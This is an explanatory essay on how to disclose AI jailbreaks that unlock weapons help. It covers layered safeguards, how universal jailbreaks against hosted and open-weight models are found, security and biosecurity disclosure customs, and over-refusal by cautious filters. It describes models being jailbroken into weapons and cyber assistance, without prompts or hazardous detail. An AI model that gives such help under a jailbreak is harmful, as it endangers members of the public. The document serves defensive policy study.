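# How to disclose AI jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons

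## What is a jailbreak that gives weapons help, and whom does it endanger?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer expert questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. Some of those answers would help a person make a weapon or break into a company's network. Developers therefore train the models to refuse requests for such help, and add filters to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Anyone who finds one has to choose whom to tell and how much to publish.

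Two older fields have customs for disclosing dangerous findings. In computer security, the finder of a software flaw tells the vendor privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. In the life sciences, research that could help someone make a weapon may go through a special review, and the dangerous details are sometimes never published. A jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons resembles both cases, because it is a flaw in a commercial product and may produce hazardous knowledge.

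### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Every request and answer passes through those servers, so the developer can add several layers of safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains refusals into the model, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and runs a slower search for abusive users.

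In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples of dangerous requests until it declines them. Its resistance to determined attackers has varied widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a test using prompts that attacking AI systems had written to defeat earlier models. With every other layer of protection switched off, Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

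Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what goes into or comes out of the model and block what looks dangerous. Running a strong classifier on every message takes a lot of computing, so developers screen in stages. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a design in which a probe of the model's internal activity, which needs little computing, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that checks both the question and the answer. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing, compared with about 1% more for the staged version.

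Account monitoring is a slower check on users. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to automated or human review, restrict what the model will do for it, or ban it. This layer matters because OpenAI thinks someone making a weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and each refusal or ban would slow them down. The company therefore worries less about one bad answer getting through.

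The model still has the capability behind these layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only one or a few. "Do Anything Now", an early prompt against ChatGPT, was universal because users could attach it to almost any request, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sexual content. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats universality as a scale, from jailbreaks that work on a single prompt, to those that work on many prompts in one domain,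 to those that work on many prompts across several domains. It grades depth separately, because a jailbreak that works for one question and answer may fail in a long conversation or when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by itself.

Developers fear universal jailbreaks most. In its account of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI argued that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one. But a single answer can be enough if it solves the problem the attacker was stuck on. In its later account of Astra, OpenAI partly addressed this gap by also giving weight to a narrow failure that enables a consequential step.

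### Uplift

Whether a jailbreak matters depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the jailbroken model than with the tools and information already available. If an elaborate trick only gets a model to repeat what is in a textbook, the model has broken its rules but given no uplift. The same trick may matter a great deal when used on a stronger model, or by someone who lacks only one piece of know-how.

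Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. OpenAI distinguishes a novice pursuing a known pathogen from an expert pursuing a new one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when run without safeguards.

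Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Anthropic saw scores on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions fall from 74% to as low as 32% under certain attacks. But the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found against GPT-5.6 Sol left the model almost as capable as before. When OpenAI ran it with blocking turned off, the model scored 83.0% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

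### Who bears the harm and who can repair it

The word "vulnerability" covers several kinds of failure in AI systems. The usual practice of telling the vendor and then the public suits some of them much better than others, as four cases show.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Who can repair it | What the endangered can do once they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary software bug | The people and firms that run the software, and those whose data they hold | The vendor writes a patch and users install it | Install the patch or switch the software off |
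| A planted instruction that turns an assistant against its user | The user | The developer | Cut the assistant's access to mail, files or payments |
| A bypass of a needless refusal | Nobody, if the request was harmless | The developer, by loosening the filter | Nothing needs doing |
| A jailbreak that gives weapons help | Strangers to both user and developer | For a hosted model, the developer alone | Very little |

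Prompt injection is the AI failure most like an ordinary software bug. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and the assistant reads it while working for its user and obeys it. The victim is a customer with a contract with the developer, a reason to complain and some means of protecting himself, so a warning helps him.

Cautious filters sometimes refuse harmless questions. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during a month of traffic to one model, but *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, found the filters on a later model quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. A biology student who gets around such a filter to finish her homework hurts no one. But if she shares her trick to help with homework, it may be universal, in which case it also works for someone who wants help with a weapon.

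When a jailbreak gives weapons help, the danger comes from the user. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. The people endangered by those attacks may never have used a chatbot. They cannot patch the model, and a public notice that it will explain a nerve agent gives them no update to install. They also have no say when the jailbreak's finder and the model's developer decide what to publish and when.

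Market pressure does little to help them either. Customers press a software vendor to fix a bug because it hurts them. An unrepaired weapons jailbreak doesn't hurt ordinary customers, but the stricter filter needed to fix it may annoy them.

This division has exceptions. A flaw in hospital software can harm patients who never chose the software, and the possible victims of a cyberattack can harden their own systems. But a hospital that knows of the flaw can act on its patients' behalf, while only governments can do that for the general public.

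### Four things a finder can release

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean releasing any of four things, and they carry very different risks.

The least that can be disclosed is that a jailbreak exists, meaning that someone has made a named model give a named kind of help. From this, an attacker learns that a search can succeed, which he could have guessed. Governments and the public learn that a safeguard has failed, but they can't judge how badly. The public learned roughly this much about the jailbreak behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and CNAS noted two weeks later that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute.

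The next kind of information is the general class of weakness, described without the means to reproduce it. For example, when Anthropic announced its newer classifiers, it described two broad classes of attack that had beaten the old ones. Other developers can use such a description to test their own systems. A more detailed description helps an attacker more, because with enough detail a skilled reader can work out the rest.

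The working prompt is the exact text or procedure that reproduces the jailbreak. Using it takes no skill. It is also what the developer needs most to fix the model, so OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit full records of their attacks. After the fix, the prompt is much less useful against that model, though it may still work on another company's.

The last kind of material is the hazardous output, the weapons help itself. People can use it without the jailbreak or the model, and fixing the model doesn't make it less dangerous. Sharing it creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Developers treat some of their own documents as information hazards. For example, OpenAI keeps its detailed weapons scenarios from the public and shares them with selected outside experts.

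Much of the argument about disclosure fails to distinguish these four items, so people who want jailbreaks made public may agree on every one of them with people who call that reckless. For example, Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing non-profit FAR.AI, want far more openness than developers now allow. Yet they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder to reveal them. The finder could publish only a high-level account, once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

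### Why the developer can fix one kind of model and not the other

A single developer controls a hosted model, so a fix reaches every user at once. The developer can retrain the model, train a classifier to recognise the new attack, or close the accounts that use it. OpenAI's best universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 10.0% of test tasks with all safeguard layers running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the jailbreak succeeded on none. If a fix fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

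Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google about how long jailbreaks take to fix. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, while Google says the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both views have some merit. Blocking a reported jailbreak can be quick, but the underlying weakness remains because a model learns the line between acceptable and forbidden requests from examples and never learns it perfectly.

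An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. People who run it on their own computers have no classifier unless they install one, and no one monitors their accounts. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the model, and users can train those away. One proposed remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this for open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on new data.

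Keeping a jailbreak secret for a while does not help fix copies of an open model that are already released, because the maker can issue a better version but cannot recall the old one. Open models are also not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well in cyber capability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even if a finder waits for a hosted model to be fixed before publishing a working prompt, people may still be able to use that prompt on an open model.

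### How often testers find universal jailbreaks

AISI's review of two years of testing found that safeguards had improved, but that at the end of 2025 every system could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

In January 2026 Anthropic reported the best defensive result up to that time. Its testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new classifiers, made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, states more specifically that nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

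But in February, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, according to CNAS, AISI needed six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

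These results contradict January's less than they seem to, because Anthropic's figure concerns CBRN questions and the GPT-5.6 Sol results concern cyber. AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its classifiers, which a real attacker would lack. How long a model goes without being jailbroken also depends as much on the testers' skill and methods as on the model. Fable 5 went through a public bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. SC Media, a security trade publication, reported that some 100,000 attempts over about 1,000 hours produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. AISI jailbroke the same model in single exchanges within hours, and extended the jailbreak to long agent tasks within days.

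The newest result, from September 2026, is OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. Four private testing firms could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. To meet them, an attack had to unlock prohibited behaviour, and it was then graded on how much of the model's ability it preserved. OpenAI also ran automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies as well. One measured part of these searches used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. Through them, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing software exploits, and it added mitigations. The company still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

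## How does security disclosure work, and which of its assumptions fail here?

Testers keep finding universal jailbreaks, so they regularly have to decide whom to tell. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately first and publish it later, which they call coordinated disclosure. This has worked fairly well for software, but the reasons it worked only partly apply to a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons.

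### From private report to public advisory

The finder first sends the vendor a private report with enough technical detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real. If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and vendors. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor themselves. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

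The finder then stays silent for an embargo period while the vendor writes and tests a fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets this period at 45 days, whether or not a fix exists by then. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days under its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the release so that users have time to install it. For example, a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.

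| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual embargo | 45 days | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix |
| The vendor needs more time | Negotiable, and longer if a technical standard or a core part of an operating system has to change | Up to 14 days more, if the vendor will have a fix by then |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Probably shorter | 7 days, with up to 3 more |

The embargo ends with a public advisory that describes the flaw and any protection against it. CERT/CC credits finders unless they ask it not to, and it includes the vendor's side in the advisory even when the vendor disputes the finding. For a finder who earns no bounty, the credit may be the main reward.

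Organizations differ on who else they tell about the flaw during the embargo. CERT/CC tells people it trusts who can help with the solution, and sometimes the operators of critical infrastructure at risk. Google's Project Zero normally tells only the vendor. It says wider sharing has led to slower fixes and a greater risk of leaks (Project Zero, 2019).

### A compromise between publishing at once and never publishing

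Coordinated disclosure grew out of a dispute between people who wanted security flaws published and people who wanted them kept quiet. The first group favored full disclosure, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes as publishing openly to force defenders to act. Many security practitioners thought defenders needed the information, while vendors and coordinators preferred a private warning first.

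At the other extreme, a finder may never publish. He may leave the matter to the vendor, keep the flaw for his own use, or sell it. Malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the vendor will, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule in October 2000. CERT/CC (2000) acknowledges that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety, and that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. But it also observes that finders with no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public to coerce the vendor.

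Other finders let vendors choose the date. Project Zero calls this older practice coordinated disclosure too, and reports that its researchers followed it for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Google (2010) argued that leaving a serious flaw unfixed for so long could be irresponsible, and suggested a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero's 90-day deadline came later, and the team has made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases.

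### What publication achieves in software

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide the best-known evidence that publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, to model how long vendors took to release a fix. Disclosure raised the chance of a vendor releasing a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

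The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, re-plotted data the team had made available, covering 2001 to 2003, and questioned whether publication speeds up fixes at all. A simple plot can't separate the effect of publication from differences between flaws and vendors. A statistical model can try to, but nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the model's figure is also an estimate, and it describes the industry as it was two decades ago.

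By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had to publish 95 of them before users had a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. From 2019 to 2021, vendors fixed 93.4% of 376 reported flaws (Schoen, 2022). These figures show that vendors can usually meet a deadline, but they include no comparison group of reports without one. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from handling other finders' reports more slowly.

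Publication also lets users protect themselves, by installing the fix or by limiting what the vulnerable program can do until one is available. Other researchers can use the details to test whether the fix works, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and redesign software to eliminate a whole class of flaws.

Attackers read security advisories too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that finders fully disclosed with attacks on flaws they released through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University course summary of research with the same findings, full disclosure made attacks come earlier but did not change their total volume.

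Even a fix can help attackers. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that fixing a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, probably because attackers take the fix apart to learn what it repairs, then target users who have not installed it. Project Zero publishes a flaw's details soon after the fix, partly because attackers will work them out anyway and defenders often can't spare the effort. Attackers can probe a hosted model after it is repaired, but they have no file to take apart, so its developer can probably keep a jailbreak secret for longer than a software vendor can keep a flaw secret.

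### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if attackers already know about it. Two 2017 studies estimated how often independent searchers find the same flaw, and their figures were quite different.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examines more than 200 exploits, the code that takes advantage of flaws, from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. None of the flaws had a public fix when the group found them. The report measures the share that other people had since discovered and made public. The median was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.76% for one-year periods, but the share was 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit remained usable for 6.9 years on average.

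At Harvard, Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 flaws reported in two web browsers, the Android phone system and an encryption library. They found that two different parties reported the same flaw 12.7% of the time overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original report. These figures are corrected from an earlier version of the study, which had counted some reports from Google's own automated testing as independent discoveries.

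Differences between the two groups of searchers explain part of the gap. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who write exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who intend to report what they find. Neither study measures how often a criminal or a hostile government knows about the same flaw, because a second finder who stays silent appears in neither dataset. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point about the RAND study and notes that the study's sample is small and possibly unusual.

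Both studies are still useful for setting an embargo. The chance that someone else finds the flaw within a few weeks is small enough to justify waiting for a fix, but over many years it becomes hard to ignore, at least for software that stays in use that long.

### Why the same balance may not hold for AI

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more. Two of its factors are whether defenders have an adequate remedy and whether people outside the research community would discover the knowledge anyway. Publishing favours defenders if the finding has an easy, complete remedy, and attackers if it has no remedy and they would not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from debates about software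 flaws, where publishing often does favour defence, and that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

One objection is that a jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a software flaw than like most AI research, because a vendor can fix it, which isn't true of a paper on a new training method. The argument is also a reason to check the balance in each case, not a reason for secrecy. The answer may differ between a working prompt and a general description, or before and after a fix.

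The custom of disclosing software flaws rests on five assumptions: that a fix closes the hole, that the people at risk can act on the news, that attackers would find the flaw anyway, that the harm is limited and recoverable, and that vendors delay unless someone presses them. For jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons, only the last assumption still largely holds.

### Does a fix close the hole?

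A software patch changes the faulty code. If a program fails to check what kind of file it has received, the vendor adds the check, and anyone can rerun the attack and see it fail. Project Zero has seen some patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, but the vendor can trace the mistake in the code and correct it.

A developer can't fix a classifier by correcting a faulty line of code, but can add examples of the new attack to its training data or make it block at a lower level of suspicion. Either change should stop the reported prompt and many variants of it, but nobody can list every message that will still get through. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that developers can't reliably predict how an AI system will treat new inputs, even ones very similar to its training examples. It calls the safeguards on hosted models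 "modestly effective" and describes a continuing arms race with attackers. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol fits that description.

The repair may not last either. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) warns that a problem solved in one version of a model can return in the next. It proposes that developers keep the evidence from each accepted report and periodically use it to retest their models. Outsiders can't easily do this themselves because they often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using.

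A stricter classifier also blocks more innocent requests. The classifier scores each message for danger and blocks those above a threshold. A harmless question about making a vaccine and a disguised one about growing a pathogen may get similar scores, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless traffic, which amounts to 5,000 wrongful refusals in ten million harmless queries. A hurried fix that doubled the rate would add another 5,000, many of them probably for people who work in biology or security. A better classifier can miss fewer dangerous requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, but building it takes longer than lowering the threshold, so a short embargo makes developers more likely to lower the threshold.

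Willis (2025), in a post for Google's team, points out that a software flaw is fixed for a user only once they install the update, and that a chip maker's fix may first have to pass through a phone company. Hosted models avoid this wait, so the extra 30 days for installation serve no purpose. A delay is still needed if the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each company has to build its own fix, and publishing as soon as the fastest one is done would expose the rest.

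### Can the people at risk act on the news?

One of the main reasons to publish a software advisory is that the people it reaches can act on it. Publishing a weapons jailbreak lacks this justification because the public can do very little about it.

CERT/CC tends to publish software flaws sooner when the threat is especially serious, and Google's team cuts its deadline from 90 days to 7 when attackers are already using a flaw, because people under attack need to know. For a weapons jailbreak, greater severity is a reason to publish later and in less detail, since the details may help an attacker.

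A finder can privately tell people who can act on a jailbreak, including staff at other developers and government testers. But this leaves out independent researchers who might have used the details to build a better defence.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

Ablon and Bogart suggest that repeat discovery may have been rare in their data because each flaw is very hard to find, or because there are so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. Jailbreaks have so far looked more like the second case, as AISI has often needed only hours to find one. A skilled attacker can then find his own jailbreak, so he has little need to wait for a publication, and fixing a single reported jailbreak does little to stop him.

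Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw has little short-term effect on what attackers can do, because turning one of its reports into a real attack takes substantial extra work. Anyone able to do that work, it reasons, could usually have found another way in. It also observes that opportunists wait for published flaws that need little more work. A working jailbreak prompt needs no more work, so less skilled attackers can use it as published. Project Zero's argument may therefore cover publishing a general description of a jailbreak, but it doesn't cover publishing the prompt.

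Better safeguards weaken the assumption further. When jailbreaks are plentiful, publishing one adds little to what a capable attacker could find. But four private testing firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. If that becomes normal, publishing a working prompt will give attackers something that is hard to find elsewhere.

### Is the harm bounded and recoverable?

Most damage from a software flaw is limited, even when it is expensive. A company can restore its files from a backup, replace stolen passwords and install a fix that stops the same attack from working again. Some attacks do more serious damage. The Stuxnet worm used four unpatched Microsoft flaws against Iran's nuclear programme, and nobody can recall medical records once thieves have copied them.

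A weapons jailbreak may cause lasting damage before the developer receives the report, because a later fix can't delete instructions that someone has already saved.

The case for firm deadlines also depends on average outcomes. Google's team accepts that a few flaws will become public without a fix, because the threat of publication makes vendors fix the other 95% sooner. This tradeoff makes sense if each failure does limited harm. But if a single failure could contribute to mass deaths, thousands of faster fixes elsewhere may not make up for it, and a good average record would be a poor measure of the danger.

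### Do vendors delay unless someone presses them?

This assumption may be even truer of weapons jailbreaks than of software, since customers have little reason to demand a fix. Outsiders often can't tell how severe the problem is or whether the developer has solved it. Some developers do respond quickly, as OpenAI did in working to block the jailbreaks AISI reported. But AISI is a government body and was testing the model by arrangement, so an unknown finder can't count on the same attention.

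In economic models of disclosure such as *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, whoever sets the length of the embargo can influence how fast the vendor works and how good the fix is. Someone who finds a weapons jailbreak needs a way to put that pressure on the vendor without releasing the working prompt.

Google's Project Zero has been trying something close to this since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It gives no technical details, and Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team was still adding entries to the list in its *Reporting Transparency* in November 2026. A similar notice about a jailbreak would tell the public which developer had received a serious report and how long the report had been pending.

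The method would need some changes. Willis designed it mainly to alert companies that build on another vendor's product, and he concedes that an early notice may bring unwelcome attention to a vendor when only that vendor can fix the flaw. An early notice about a weapons jailbreak would be meant to draw that attention. Software notices also put pressure on vendors partly because the finder promises to publish everything at the deadline. A finder who will never release the prompt puts less pressure on the vendor, and would need to add to it in another way, such as by reporting to a government or publishing a general account.

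### A wider notion of "flaw"

Some reports fail before timing becomes an issue because the vendor doesn't accept that it has a vulnerability. The standard catalogue of software flaws defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected product. A weapons jailbreak can arguably leave all three intact, because the attacker doesn't need to steal data from the model, alter its files or disrupt service for other users.

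Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader term, "flaw", which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer would first publish a document stating what the model is for, what it should not do and which weaknesses are already known. A finder would then submit inputs and outputs that show a violation. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data from the developer.

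The appeal matters most for dangerous findings. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can usually do little except publish, as Google's team does when a vendor says it won't fix a flaw. A panel would let the finder of a weapons jailbreak contest the rejection without making the jailbreak public.

But the developer would write the document that the panel uses to judge it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a developer that rules certain attacks out of scope and says its model has no protections. They partly address this by letting the panel extend the scope to common uses the developer didn't foresee, and by letting it recommend public disclosure of a harmful problem outside the stated scope. Weapons work will never be a common use, so only the power to recommend disclosure would help. Public disclosure may be the wrong remedy for this kind of flaw.

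The standard of proof also suits weapons jailbreaks poorly. A developer could reject a report because its samples were statistically unrepresentative. That makes sense for bias, since one skewed picture proves little about an image generator, but one complete set of weapons instructions may be enough to do harm. Cattell and colleagues allow that some failures are unacceptable even once, though someone would have to decide in advance which ones.

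The report format from Cattell and colleagues also requires inputs and outputs, which here would be the working prompt and the hazardous answer. Every panel member who saw them would add to the risk of a leak. For a 2024 trial at the hacker conference DEF CON, Cattell and colleagues planned to make all the data public, which suits reports about a biased hiring tool much better than reports of a jailbreak that gives weapons help.

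## How do the life sciences decide what not to publish?

Since the early 2000s, scientists, journals and the US government have tried to review hazardous biological research before it starts and to withhold some of the findings. Once a journal has published a way to make a virus more dangerous, there is no quick fix, and a vaccine may take years. A developer can fix a weapons jailbreak more easily, but the hazardous answers it has already produced remain dangerous.

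### Harm from true information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes several ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can guide someone even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which helps an attacker choose among far more possible methods than he can investigate.

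A working prompt and the hazardous output it produces are both data hazards. A general description of the weakness is an idea hazard, and announcing only that a jailbreak exists is mostly an attention hazard. Even the least detailed disclosure therefore carries some risk, though usually much less than publishing the prompt.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme shows that these risks are real. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from a RAND Corporation centre that studies biological threats, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader, started the programme after studying Western biomedical journals and books. In a memo that a reporter later recovered in Kabul, he wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. The group built a crude laboratory but never carried out an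 anthrax attack, so the open literature guided its efforts but did not provide everything it needed.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) applied Bostrom's idea to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argued that biosecurity rules suit dangerous materials, which a laboratory can lock in a freezer, much better than dangerous information. They recommended that scientists anticipate hazards before doing the work, estimate how much a finding would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most favours the good actors over the bad ones. Scientists would then decide how much detail to share, with whom and when, as well as whether to publish.

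Two cases show how differently life scientists have decided what to publish. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They published in full, and critics worried that the same approach might work on smallpox. In 2013 a team in California reported what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, because existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it. Government scientists later found that one of those antitoxins worked, which removed most of the reason for secrecy. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for other laboratories to check the original claim.

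### What counts as dual-use research of concern

After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Research Council considered which biological research might help someone build a weapon. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, published them in full. The National Academies' workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) trace to that report the origin of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

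The list has lasted. The seven outcomes in the US policy of July 2026 overlap heavily with the seven experiments of 2004.

| Experiments of concern, 2004 | Closest outcome in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Making a pathogen resist useful drugs | Resisting prevention or treatment, or evading detection |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
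| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Increasing stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Changing which species a pathogen infects | Changing the host range or the tissues an agent infects |
| Evading diagnosis or detection | Combined with drug resistance |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry |
| No entry | Making a host population more susceptible |
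| No entry | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is only a subset of the research that someone could misuse, which includes much of biology. The 2024 US policy defined it as life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". The misuse must also pose a significant threat to public health and safety, crops or other plants, animals, the environment, military equipment and supplies, or national security.

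A working prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon could meet most of this definition, because anyone can use it without modification and the threat may be significant. But it is debatable whether attacking a chatbot is life-science research, and a jailbreak that gives help with chemical or cyber weapons clearly isn't.

### The bird flu papers

The hardest test of these ideas came in 2011, when two teams with US government funding separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which used a hybrid of bird flu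 and the 2009 pandemic strain, sent its paper to *Nature*.

The government asked the NSABB to examine both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never given such advice before, and in 2005 it had supported publishing research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. The journals were free to ignore the board but were prepared to cooperate, though they wanted the government to create a system for giving the full papers to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

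Supporters of withholding argued that a virus with even a fraction of H5N1's death rate could kill millions if it spread like seasonal flu, and that a tested method might save an attacker years of work. They also doubted the immediate benefit of publication, since many countries with bird flu lacked the laboratories to find particular mutations in time to act on them.

Opponents of redaction replied that some of the mutations had already appeared in wild viruses, and surveillance teams needed to know which ones to worry about. They also thought it had come too late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, colleagues and reviewers had seen the manuscripts, and a specialist could work out much of the rest from earlier papers.

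The plan for restricted access failed within two months. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, a group of mostly flu researchers concluded that nobody could quickly decide who would hold the withheld details, who would qualify to see them and how to keep them from leaking. US export rules also made it harder to share the details with foreign scientists. The group preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full.

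In March the board examined revised manuscripts. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, and officials had briefed members on the value of the findings for surveillance. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had biased the meeting towards that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him the export licence it required.

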